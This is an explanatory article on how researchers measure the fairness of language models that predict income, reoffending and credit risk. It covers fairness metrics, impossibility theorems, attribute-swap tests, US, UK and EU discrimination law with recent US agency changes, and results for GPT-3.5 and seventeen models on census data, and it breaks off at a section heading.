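# Fairness of large language models in income prediction and other high-stakes decisions: which sensitive attributes matter and why

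## What does it mean for a language model to judge people unfairly?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that have learned from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Because they can respond to almost any question in plain words, people also ask them about other people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers examine whether the answers depend on personal characteristics such as sex, race or age. A characteristic they test for unequal treatment is called a "sensitive attribute", or usually a "protected attribute" if the law covers it.

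Most of the fairness definitions in this research predate the language models. Statisticians and computer scientists developed them for the risk scores that banks and courts use. The definitions conflict, so a model can meet one and fail another. Some studies report that step-by-step reasoning makes models fairer, while others report that it makes them less fair. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, attribute this disagreement in large part to the studies measuring fairness in different ways.

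### How a model reaches a decision about a person

Most experiments start from a table with one row per person. The experimenter writes the row out as text, adds a question and sends the result, the prompt, to the model. An income prompt can be as short as this:

> Age: 41. Sex: female. Education: bachelor's degree. Occupation: sales. Marital status: divorced. Hours worked per week: 45.
> Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Answer Yes or No.

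*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compared nine ways of writing a table row as text, from a bare list of column names and values to sentences composed by another language model. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) still uses a plain format, with one line per person that includes race and sex. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses messier records, testing models on a housing-placement task that draws on real case notes from social services.

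A prompt like the one above is zero-shot, because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt first shows the model some other people together with the correct answers. This use of the two terms follows the definitions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where "few" typically meant a few dozen; fairness studies often make do with less. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness of ChatGPT*, used four solved cases, one for each combination of group and outcome, after finding that ChatGPT needed examples to predict accurately. (Usage varies a little. When Hegselmann's group writes "few-shot", the model has gone through further training on the solved cases, which do not appear in the prompt.)

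The simplest way to get a decision from a language model is to take the word it writes. Many experimenters instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next word. They take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescale them to add up to one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. A score above one half counts as a yes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, did this with the answer letters A and B. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, since models tend to favour an option for its position. They also tried asking the model directly for a probability.

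The cut-off can matter as much as the score. In tests by Cruz and colleagues, one version of Google's Gemma 7B ranked people by income quite well, giving a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner 84% of the time. But its scores clustered at the top of the scale, so it marked almost everyone as a high earner, and only 37% of its answers were right.

### Measuring the difference between groups

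Suppose that a model predicts income for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that 300 of the men and 100 of the women really earn above some threshold. Y = 1 means that a person really earns above the threshold, Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts they do, and A is the person's sex, m or f. A group's **base rate** is the share of its members who really earn above the threshold. The women's base rate, written P(Y = 1 | A = f), is 10%, and the men's is 30%.

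Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the high earners of each sex (its true positive rate) and wrongly marks 10% of everyone else as high earners (its false positive rate). In a group of 1,000 men, 300 of whom are high earners, it marks 240 of the high earners and 70 of the others, for a total of 310. In a group of 1,000 women, 100 of whom are high earners, it marks 80 of the high earners and 90 of the others, for a total of 170.

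The **group gap**, also known as the statistical parity difference, compares the shares that receive the favourable prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = f) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m)

Here it is 17% − 31%, or 14 points to the disadvantage of women. The **equal-opportunity gap** makes the same comparison but looks only at people who truly have the outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = f) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = m)

That comes to 80% − 80% = 0. The measure follows from a definition by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who had in mind people who would pay back a loan and so deserve the same chance of getting it. Their stricter condition, **equalized odds**, demands equal false positive rates as well:

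P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = f) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = m), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The invented model meets this condition too. Anyone who checks only its error rates will call it fair.

For someone who has to act on the predictions, however, a positive prediction is much less reliable for women than for men. Of the 310 men the model marks as high earners, 240 really are, so the prediction is right 77% of the time. Of the 170 women it marks, 80 are high earners, so the prediction is right 47% of the time.

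For scores, the corresponding standard is **calibration**. Of the people with a score of 70%, 70% should turn out to have the outcome, and this should hold in each group separately. With S for the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Language models often miss this standard even when all groups are counted together. Cruz's team sorted people into ten bands by score and measured the average distance between the scores and the real frequencies. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the distance was 24 points when the model picked a letter and 5 points when it had to state a probability. They also found failures by group. A version of Mixtral 8x22B, one of the two worst cases among 17 models, gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income.

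### Why the criteria conflict

In general, even a better model cannot satisfy all of these conditions at once. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three fairness conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for members of the two groups who truly have the outcome, and equal average scores for those who do not.

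The core of the reasoning is short. In a group with base rate p, calibration forces the average score to equal p. Let x be the average score of the group's true high earners and z the average score of everyone else. The average for the whole group is then p·x + (1 − p)·z. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives

z = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

If two groups share the same x and the same z but differ in p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and z = 0, which means the model never makes a mistake. The argument holds however the scores are produced, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it applies equally to human decision-makers. Even satisfying the three demands approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

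Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV be the share of positive predictions that are right, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. In any group,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

So if two groups differ in p and have the same PPV, they cannot also have the same pair of error rates. In the income example, if positive predictions must be right 77% of the time for women as well, and the model must still recognise 80% of high-earning women, the women's false positive rate has to fall from 10% to 2.6%. If the model must instead mark equal shares of women and men as high earners, it has to mark 310 women, and most of the additions are mistakes.

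| | Men | Women, equal error rates | Women, equally reliable predictions | Women, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as high earners | 310 | 170 | 103 | 310 |
| Of these, truly high earners | 240 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Positive prediction is right | 77% | 47% | 77% | 26% |
| Group gap to men | | 14 points | 21 points | 0 |

The equal-opportunity gap is zero in every column. Equal opportunity is a weak requirement, so a study that reports only this gap leaves many questions about fairness unanswered.

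Both theorems arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that rates how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score that meets Northpointe's standard must produce unequal error rates.

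The arithmetic does not determine which demand to give up, and each has critics. Hardt and colleagues object to equal shares because a lender could achieve them by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Equal shares would also rule out a perfect predictor, which has a 20-point gap between groups in the income example. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criticize equal error rates. When the distribution of risk differs between two groups, their error rates will differ even if the model assesses every individual accurately. They also think calibration is not enough, because a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, and turn down creditworthy minority applicants with a perfectly calibrated score.

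There is still a serious argument for equal shares. All the other criteria treat the recorded outcome as the truth. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that anyone who believes the recorded differences between groups are measurement errors has good reason to ask for equal decision rates. Arrest records are the standard example, because police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same offence. The argument is weaker for income, because a survey records roughly what it sets out to record, whatever the reasons women earn less.

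When error rates are equal, the group gap equals (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the difference in base rates, which in the example is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. The gap can then never exceed the difference in base rates, so if a model's group gap is wider than the real gap between the groups, its error rates must be unequal. A narrower gap does not show that the error rates are equal, and even a gap near zero can be worthless as evidence of fairness. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference between men and women when GPT-3.5 assessed German loan applicants. This was because the model rated nearly everyone a good credit risk, and it was about as accurate as a coin toss.

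### Different outcomes, or a reaction to the attribute itself

All the measures so far use only the predictions, the real outcomes and the group labels. Two different models could pick out the same 310 men and 170 women. One might have no information about sex and use occupation and working hours. The other might read the word "female" and require stronger evidence before it predicts a high income. Hardt's team proved that no measure based only on those three inputs can distinguish between certain mechanisms, even though people may well regard one as fairer than another.

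An **attribute-swap test** looks at the mechanism more directly. The experimenter runs each record twice, changing only the sensitive attribute or a signal of it, such as a first name, and counts how often the decision changes. For N records, the flip rate is

(number of records i for which Ŷᵢ(f) ≠ Ŷᵢ(m)) / N

where Ŷᵢ(f) is the prediction for record i with the sex given as female. Li's study of ChatGPT reports this figure next to the group gap, and on the COMPAS records the two point in opposite directions:

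| Model | Group gap, Black and white defendants | Decisions that change when race changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, four solved examples | 31.5 points | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression | 22.3 points | 15.4% |
| Small neural network | 13.1 points | 26.8% |

ChatGPT is the least fair of the three by the first column and the fairest by the second. Most of its gap must have come from the other entries in the record, which included prior charges and the COMPAS score.

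Flips can also cancel out, so a model can treat men and women almost equally as groups even though sex changes its decision for some individuals. Pan and colleagues swapped the sex in 5,000 income records, changing only one word and its pronouns, and gave both versions to Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. The decision changed for nearly 400 records (7.9%), but the share of "Yes" answers differed by only 0.6 points between the male and female versions. Most of these flips appeared only when the model reasoned first. Of those, 186 favoured the male version and 176 the female one.

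Interpreting such a number requires knowing the effect of an irrelevant edit, because decisions in borderline cases may well flip when an age changes from 41 to 42. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that act on their decisions, applies a related rule to scores. Some spread between groups will appear by chance, so when a test compares six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores needs a noise baseline computed over the same number of groups.

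The swap test has a deeper limit because of **proxies**, features that carry information about a sensitive attribute without naming it, such as "husband" for sex or a neighbourhood for race. Deleting the attribute therefore rarely solves the problem. Liu and colleagues removed the entry for sex from records in the Adult dataset, which contains US census data from 1994, and asked GPT-3.5 to predict income again. The remaining entries still produced a group gap of 29 points, down from 40, and an equal-opportunity gap of 27, down from 48.

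Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give an example in which a proxy does all the harm. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that never asks about ethnicity and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. A swap test would find nothing, since there is no entry for ethnicity to swap. Their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, therefore asks for more. The prediction for a man must be the same as it would have been had he been a woman, with everything that follows from being a woman changed too:

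P(Ŷ[A ← m] = 1 | X = x, A = m) = P(Ŷ[A ← f] = 1 | X = x, A = m)

X is the rest of the record, and the arrow marks the imagined change. Silva (2024) uses constructed cases in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* to show that equal shares do not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

The stricter criterion is hard to apply because someone has to decide which parts of a person's life would have been different if the attribute had been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the verdict depends on that choice. Nearly all experiments on language models use the simple swap instead. This can produce odd records, such as a woman whose relationship entry is still "husband", and it measures only how the stated attribute affects the model's output.

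A finding that sex or race "matters" to a model may mean that groups end up with different outcomes, whatever features cause the difference, or that the model reacts to the attribute itself, so that the same person with a different label would get a different answer. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) separates the two experimentally. Five language models wrote explanations for people whom a conventional algorithm had turned down, for instance for credit or a promotion. Each model wrote under three conditions, with the sensitive attribute disclosed, withheld or swapped. Differences between groups that remain when the attribute is withheld must come from the other features, and differences between the original and swapped versions of the same person must come from the attribute.

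Both kinds occurred. The explanations contained more false statements for some groups because those groups more often had the feature values that triggered them. The sensitive attribute itself affected how much of the decision an explanation covered and how negative it sounded. Withholding the attribute removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but fixing the false statements required a more accurate model.

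## Which attributes does the law protect, and against what?

Discrimination law makes roughly the same distinction as the researchers do. It forbids treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and in many settings it also restricts neutral rules that harm one group more than another. The protected attributes vary with the type of decision. For example, US lenders must ignore some attributes that federal law lets employers consider.

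### The lists for jobs, credit and housing

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, sex, national origin and religion in employment, as Olson and Savage (2026) note in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*. Separate statutes add disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and HUD, the federal housing department, lists seven protected attributes under it: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Familial status mostly means having children under 18 at home. Unlike the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act names marital status, age and income from public assistance, but it does not name disability or children. A mortgage applicant can rely on both acts.

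| Attribute | US jobs | US credit | US housing | UK jobs | EU jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, religion | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Age | from 40 | yes, with exceptions | no | yes | yes |
| Disability | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sexual orientation | yes, as part of sex | unsettled | unsettled | yes | yes |
| Marital status | no | yes | no | married people and civil partners | no |
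| Children at home | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Public assistance | no | yes | no | no | no |

The table shows only the main statutes, and US states and EU countries often add to them. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a single list of nine characteristics, which also includes gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity. Some of the nine do not apply in every setting. For example, the rules on renting and selling property do not cover age or marriage.

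EU directives protect people against racial discrimination in jobs, services and housing, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 2026, goes further by forbidding lenders to discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include social origin, property and political opinion.

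### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, **disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. **Disparate impact** occurs when a practice that applies equally to everyone disadvantages one group more, without a good enough reason. The European and British equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination.

The attribute-swap test, which changes only the sensitive attribute in a record, fits disparate treatment best. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the test for causation in nearly the same way: change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A changed decision is evidence of disparate treatment but not proof, because American plaintiffs usually have to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an employer buys a model with a bias that nobody chose. Direct discrimination in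 Europe requires no intent, so a changed decision should carry more weight there. Even if the decision doesn't change, an employer who deliberately uses a proxy, such as a postcode, to exclude a group is still engaging in disparate treatment.

Disparate impact analysis starts from the group gap, the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company had required diplomas and test scores without showing that they were needed for the jobs. SHRM's *DOJ opinion calls disparate impact theory unconstitutional* recounts that Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

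A disparate impact case usually has three steps, which *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes for housing. The plaintiff shows that a policy causes a disparity. The defendant must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Depending on the court, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory policy that would serve the same purpose. *DOJ issues opinion stating EEOC disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Parsons Behle, gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude far more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it.

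Since 1978, US agencies have judged the size of a disparity by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the invented income example, the model marked 31% of men and 17% of women as high earners, a ratio of 55%, so it fails the rule despite its equal error rates. To pass, it would have to mark at least 248 women instead of 170, and if it still found 80 of the 100 high earners among them, about two thirds of its positive predictions for women would be wrong. Because the rule uses a ratio, a three-point gap passes when the rates are 90% and 93% but fails when they are 3% and 6%.

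Researchers sometimes apply the rule to tests it does not fit. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) cites it in setting a threshold for an attribute-swap test. The paper counts a model-written program as biased when changing the attribute changes the outcome for 10% of people. That threshold may be a sensible way to filter out noise, but the law on disparate treatment has no such allowance, so even one woman turned down because of her sex has a claim.

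### Why income is usually a lawful ground

None of the US statutes above lists income as a protected attribute, even though it differs by sex, race, age and disability. A lender who rejects low earners of every group alike is not treating anyone differently because of those attributes. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to age, holding that an employer who acts on years of service does not thereby act on age, although the two are correlated. Rejecting low earners may still have a disparate impact, but lenders have an obvious justification, since income directly affects whether a borrower can repay.

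US credit rules let a lender consider how much an applicant earns and how long the income is likely to last, but not discount income because it comes from public assistance. Some states and cities also bar landlords from rejecting tenants because they would pay with housing vouchers.

The justification covers a person's actual income, such as the figure on a payslip. It is much weaker for income that a model has guessed, because a bank that has a language model estimate earnings from sex, marital status and occupation is using sex and marital status.

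### Limits on separate cut-offs for each group

An engineer could close a gap between groups by lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Since 1991, however, Title VII has forbidden employers in the United States to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Throwing out test results can also be unlawful. The city of New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The Court did not decide whether discarding results to avoid disparate impact also violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (The Volokh Conspiracy,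 2026). It left employers free to consider fairness when designing a test.

In credit, separate cut-offs by race or sex would be disparate treatment too. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as an applicant's age does not count against them if they are 62 or over. British employers may favour a candidate from an under-represented group only if the other candidate is no better qualified.

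### What US agencies have done since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281), as Harrold explains in *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. Agencies can stop enforcing the doctrine and repeal their own rules, but they cannot repeal a statute, so the order has less effect where Congress has written the doctrine into law or the Supreme Court has recognized it.

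Protection against disparate impact has its firmest legal basis in employment, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, ordered its offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by September 30, 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It also withdrew guidance on AI and disability. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the EEOC's hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, embody an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In the Office's view, an employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, as CWC summarises in *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised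 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These actions don't change Title VII, and the law firm Ogletree stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it.

The law has changed most for credit. The note to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that on April 22, 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The same rule stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been a lawful way to favour underserved groups. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the rule took effect on July 21. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms have sued, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments run until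 January 12, 2027. For now, a US lender whose model produces a large gap between groups faces little federal risk under this act unless someone can show intent to discriminate.

In housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to drop its disparate-impact regulations. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so plaintiffs could still bring them without the regulations. For programmes that receive federal money, the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions on race, colour and national origin in December 2025. LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* reports that the health department did the same on July 24, 2026. The health department's change matters for medical AI because many hospitals receive federal funds.

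### What the court decided in the Workday case

The most closely watched test of these doctrines is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's applicant-screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability to proceed. It dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

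Judge Rita Lin issued two important orders in 2026. On March 6, she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute, HR Dive (2026) reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot. Neither of Lin's orders found that the software discriminates.

The order of June 22 dealt mainly with what the plaintiffs could add to their complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through it in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*:

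- Claims under California law can proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
- One plaintiff can proceed with a disability claim based on proxies, such as medical leave. Lin decided that an earlier order had allowed this amendment, and did not decide whether the software uses such proxies.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiff had no permission to add it.
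- For the same reason, the plaintiffs could not argue that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants.

Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would answer a charge of disparate treatment, but a tool can have a disparate impact without any information about race. Proving disparate impact requires data on group membership, which is scarce in this case. Workday says the material it had to hand over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A ruling in June also let the company keep its own bias tests confidential, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On March 9, 2027, the court is due to hear arguments on whether they can continue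 as a group and whether applicants can sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability.

### Rules that require testing in advance

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, and a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

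The EU's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act also lets providers process data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The providers' duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

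### Where audits and the law diverge

Chen and colleagues count socioeconomic status as a protected attribute, but none of the US statutes above protects it. US federal law also has no general protection for political opinion in private employment, although bias tests often include it. Criminal records are protected only indirectly, because rejecting applicants who have them can have a disparate impact by race. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on the subject (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An age test that compares applicants aged 25 and 35 also measures a difference in treatment that the federal age statute permits.

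Several clearly protected attributes get little attention. New York's audits leave out age, disability and religion. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on thousands of real job postings but varied only race and gender, which first names can signal easily. Audits seldom cover pregnancy, children at home or public assistance. The Adult census records used for income prediction have no column for religion or disability. They have one for marital status, which experimenters usually leave in the prompt as an ordinary feature, although a US lender that used it to score applicants would generally be breaking the law.

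## What happens when a language model predicts income?

Language models that predict income from census records usually produce a wider gap between men and women than the one in the records. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did this in 2023, and several models from 2025 still do. Ordinary statistical classifiers trained on the same records come much closer to the recorded gap, and most are also more accurate.

### The census records

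Most of the experiments use the Adult dataset, which Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi extracted from 1994 census data and which covers 48,842 people. Each row has 14 entries about one person, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex, and records whether the person earned more than $50,000. About a quarter did, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 75% of the time, and an accuracy near that figure is not impressive.

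In 2021, Ding, Hardt and two colleagues published a successor, ACSIncome. It draws on the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of about 3.2 million people, and covers employed people over 16. The task is again to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, now from ten entries that include race and sex. In the 2018 edition, 37% of people were above that threshold, partly because of inflation. In 2018, $85,000 bought about as much as $50,000 had in 1994.

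The same studies often use two other datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. German Credit contains records of a German bank's loan applicants, classified as good or bad risks, with amounts in Deutschmarks.

### GPT-3.5 on the 1994 records

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the Adult dataset without giving it any solved examples. They kept ten of the 14 attributes, leaving out race and country of origin to focus on sex, and repeated the test five times. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a small neural network.

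The second and third rows of this table are their results. The other rows follow from those results and the accuracy they report for each sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Really earn above $50,000 | 13% | 30% |
| Marked as high earners | 6.5% | 46.4% |
| High earners recognised | 35.7% | 84.0% |
| Others wrongly marked as high earners | 2% | 30% |
| Positive prediction is right | 71% | 55% |

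The group gap is 40 points, more than twice the real difference of about 17. The equal-opportunity gap is 48 points, because the model missed nearly two thirds of the high-earning women but only a sixth of the high-earning men. Its high-earner predictions were also correct more often for women than for men, so in effect women needed a stronger record to get the same prediction.

None of this is visible in accuracy by group. GPT-3.5 classified 90% of the women and 74% of the men correctly. The higher figure for women doesn't necessarily reflect a bias in their favour, because so few women in the data are high earners that answering "no" for every one of them would have been right 87% of the time. The random forest and the neural network classified 91% to 92% of the women and 82% of the men correctly, and the network's equal-opportunity gap was 12 points.

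The prompt may explain some of the errors, because it used the phrase "exceeds $50K/yr" without mentioning that the incomes were from 1994. A model that treated the threshold as recent dollars would label too many people as high earners, and GPT-3.5 did label too many men that way. But the missing date can't explain why it labeled only half as many women as high earners as it should have, since the same mistake should have raised that number too.

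On the COMPAS records, the pattern was similar but less extreme. GPT-3.5 predicted that 40% of Black defendants and 82% of other defendants would not reoffend, a gap of 42 percentage points, compared with 27 for the random forest and 28 for the neural network. All three models were right about two thirds of the time, so GPT-3.5's larger gap did not come with higher accuracy, even though its prompt included the commercial COMPAS risk rating.

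The results barely changed between runs, with standard deviations below half a point for GPT-3.5 on Adult. This shows only that the model's answers about the same people were consistent. A different sample of people could change the results by more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one language model, with one wording of the question.

### Why the gap vanished on German Credit

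By the usual measures, GPT-3.5's result on German Credit was the fairest in the study. The gap between women and men was near zero because the model rated almost everyone a good risk. It gave that rating to 98.0% of the women and 98.4% of the men, including 100% of the women and 97% of the men who really were good risks.

GPT-3.5's predictions were useless, since they were right for only 47% of the women and 56% of the men. The group gap, the equal-opportunity gap and equalized odds don't require a model to tell good risks from bad ones. A model that approves everyone has an approval rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% in every group, so both gaps are zero and it satisfies equalized odds. A model that rejects everyone also passes, because all three rates are 0% in every group.

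Liu and colleagues suspect that the entries were too vague for the model. The prompt described an applicant's savings as "little", for instance, and left out credit history, which is in the original data. The trained classifiers also did poorly on these entries. The random forest was right 58% to 60% of the time, and the neural network 53% to 56%.

A near-zero gap between groups is therefore worth reporting only with the approval rates and the accuracy of always giving the same answer. It also helps to check the scores behind the decisions, because a model that approves nearly everyone at a cut-off of 0.5 may still give one group lower scores. A lender who raised the cut-off would then find a gap that the first test missed.

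### Seventeen models on newer records

Cruz and colleagues examined such scores for 17 models on ACSIncome. They told each model that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018, then listed the ten entries and repeated the census question about income. They used both scoring methods described earlier. For stated probabilities, they started the answer with "0." and let the model supply the next digits. The table below shows the results from the answer letters.

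They tested the scores on 160,000 people and trained two conventional methods, logistic regression and XGBoost, on another 1.5 million. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each entry. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and is widely regarded as the best method for data in tables.

| | Ranks a high earner above a low earner | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 86% | 78% |
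| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 86% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 90% | 82% |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, even though they were given no solved examples. This may be partly because they could use job titles. The census data store occupations as more than 500 numeric codes, which logistic regression can make little use of. Shuffling occupations among people hurt the rankings of the Llama 3 models much more than those of XGBoost, which depended more on age and working hours.

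The models ranked people well but were worse at turning that ranking into right answers, because their scores were poorly calibrated. The scores changed clearly with post-training, the stage after initial training on large text collections that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Before post-training, the scores clustered around one half. Afterwards, many were close to 0 or 1, and the models were badly overconfident. Asking directly for a probability made most post-trained models better calibrated but slightly worse at ranking.

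For race, the researchers compared white, Black and Asian people, the three largest groups in the data. The largest differences were between Black and Asian people, at 17 points for the version of Mixtral 8x22B described earlier and 13 points for Yi 34B. Both were post-trained models. With a cut-off of one half, a Black person would need better prospects than an Asian person for either model to predict a high income.

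The other models showed no differences as striking as these, but that does not mean they were neutral. The post-trained ones mostly leaned the same way to a lesser extent, while the versions from before post-training leaned the other way. To measure the direction, Cruz and colleagues averaged the difference between score and outcome within each group:

(1 / n) × the sum of (rᵢ − yᵢ)

Here n is the number of people in the group, rᵢ is the score of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person really has a high income and 0 otherwise. A negative result means the group's scores are too low on average. Subtracting one group's result from another's shows which group has the undue advantage.

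The proposed explanation works even if race has no direct effect on the models' scores. Suppose that 25% of one group and 50% of another have high incomes, and that a model gives everybody a score near 45%. It overrates the first group by about 20 points and underrates the second by about 5. Now suppose that training pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Scores rise for people who already seemed likely to be high earners and fall for the rest, which favours the group with more high earners. In the census data, Black people are more often low earners and Asian people more often high earners, so scores that are too similar would favour Black people, and scores that are too extreme would favour Asian people.

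A shuffling test gave a similar result. When the researchers shuffled one entry at a time among people, shuffling race damaged the rankings least, averaged across models. They conclude that the models they examined do not explicitly rely on race, sex or age to estimate income. That conclusion may be a little strong, because the test measures how much an entry helps to rank the whole population and could miss an effect that lowers the scores of one small group.

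### Had the models already seen the data?

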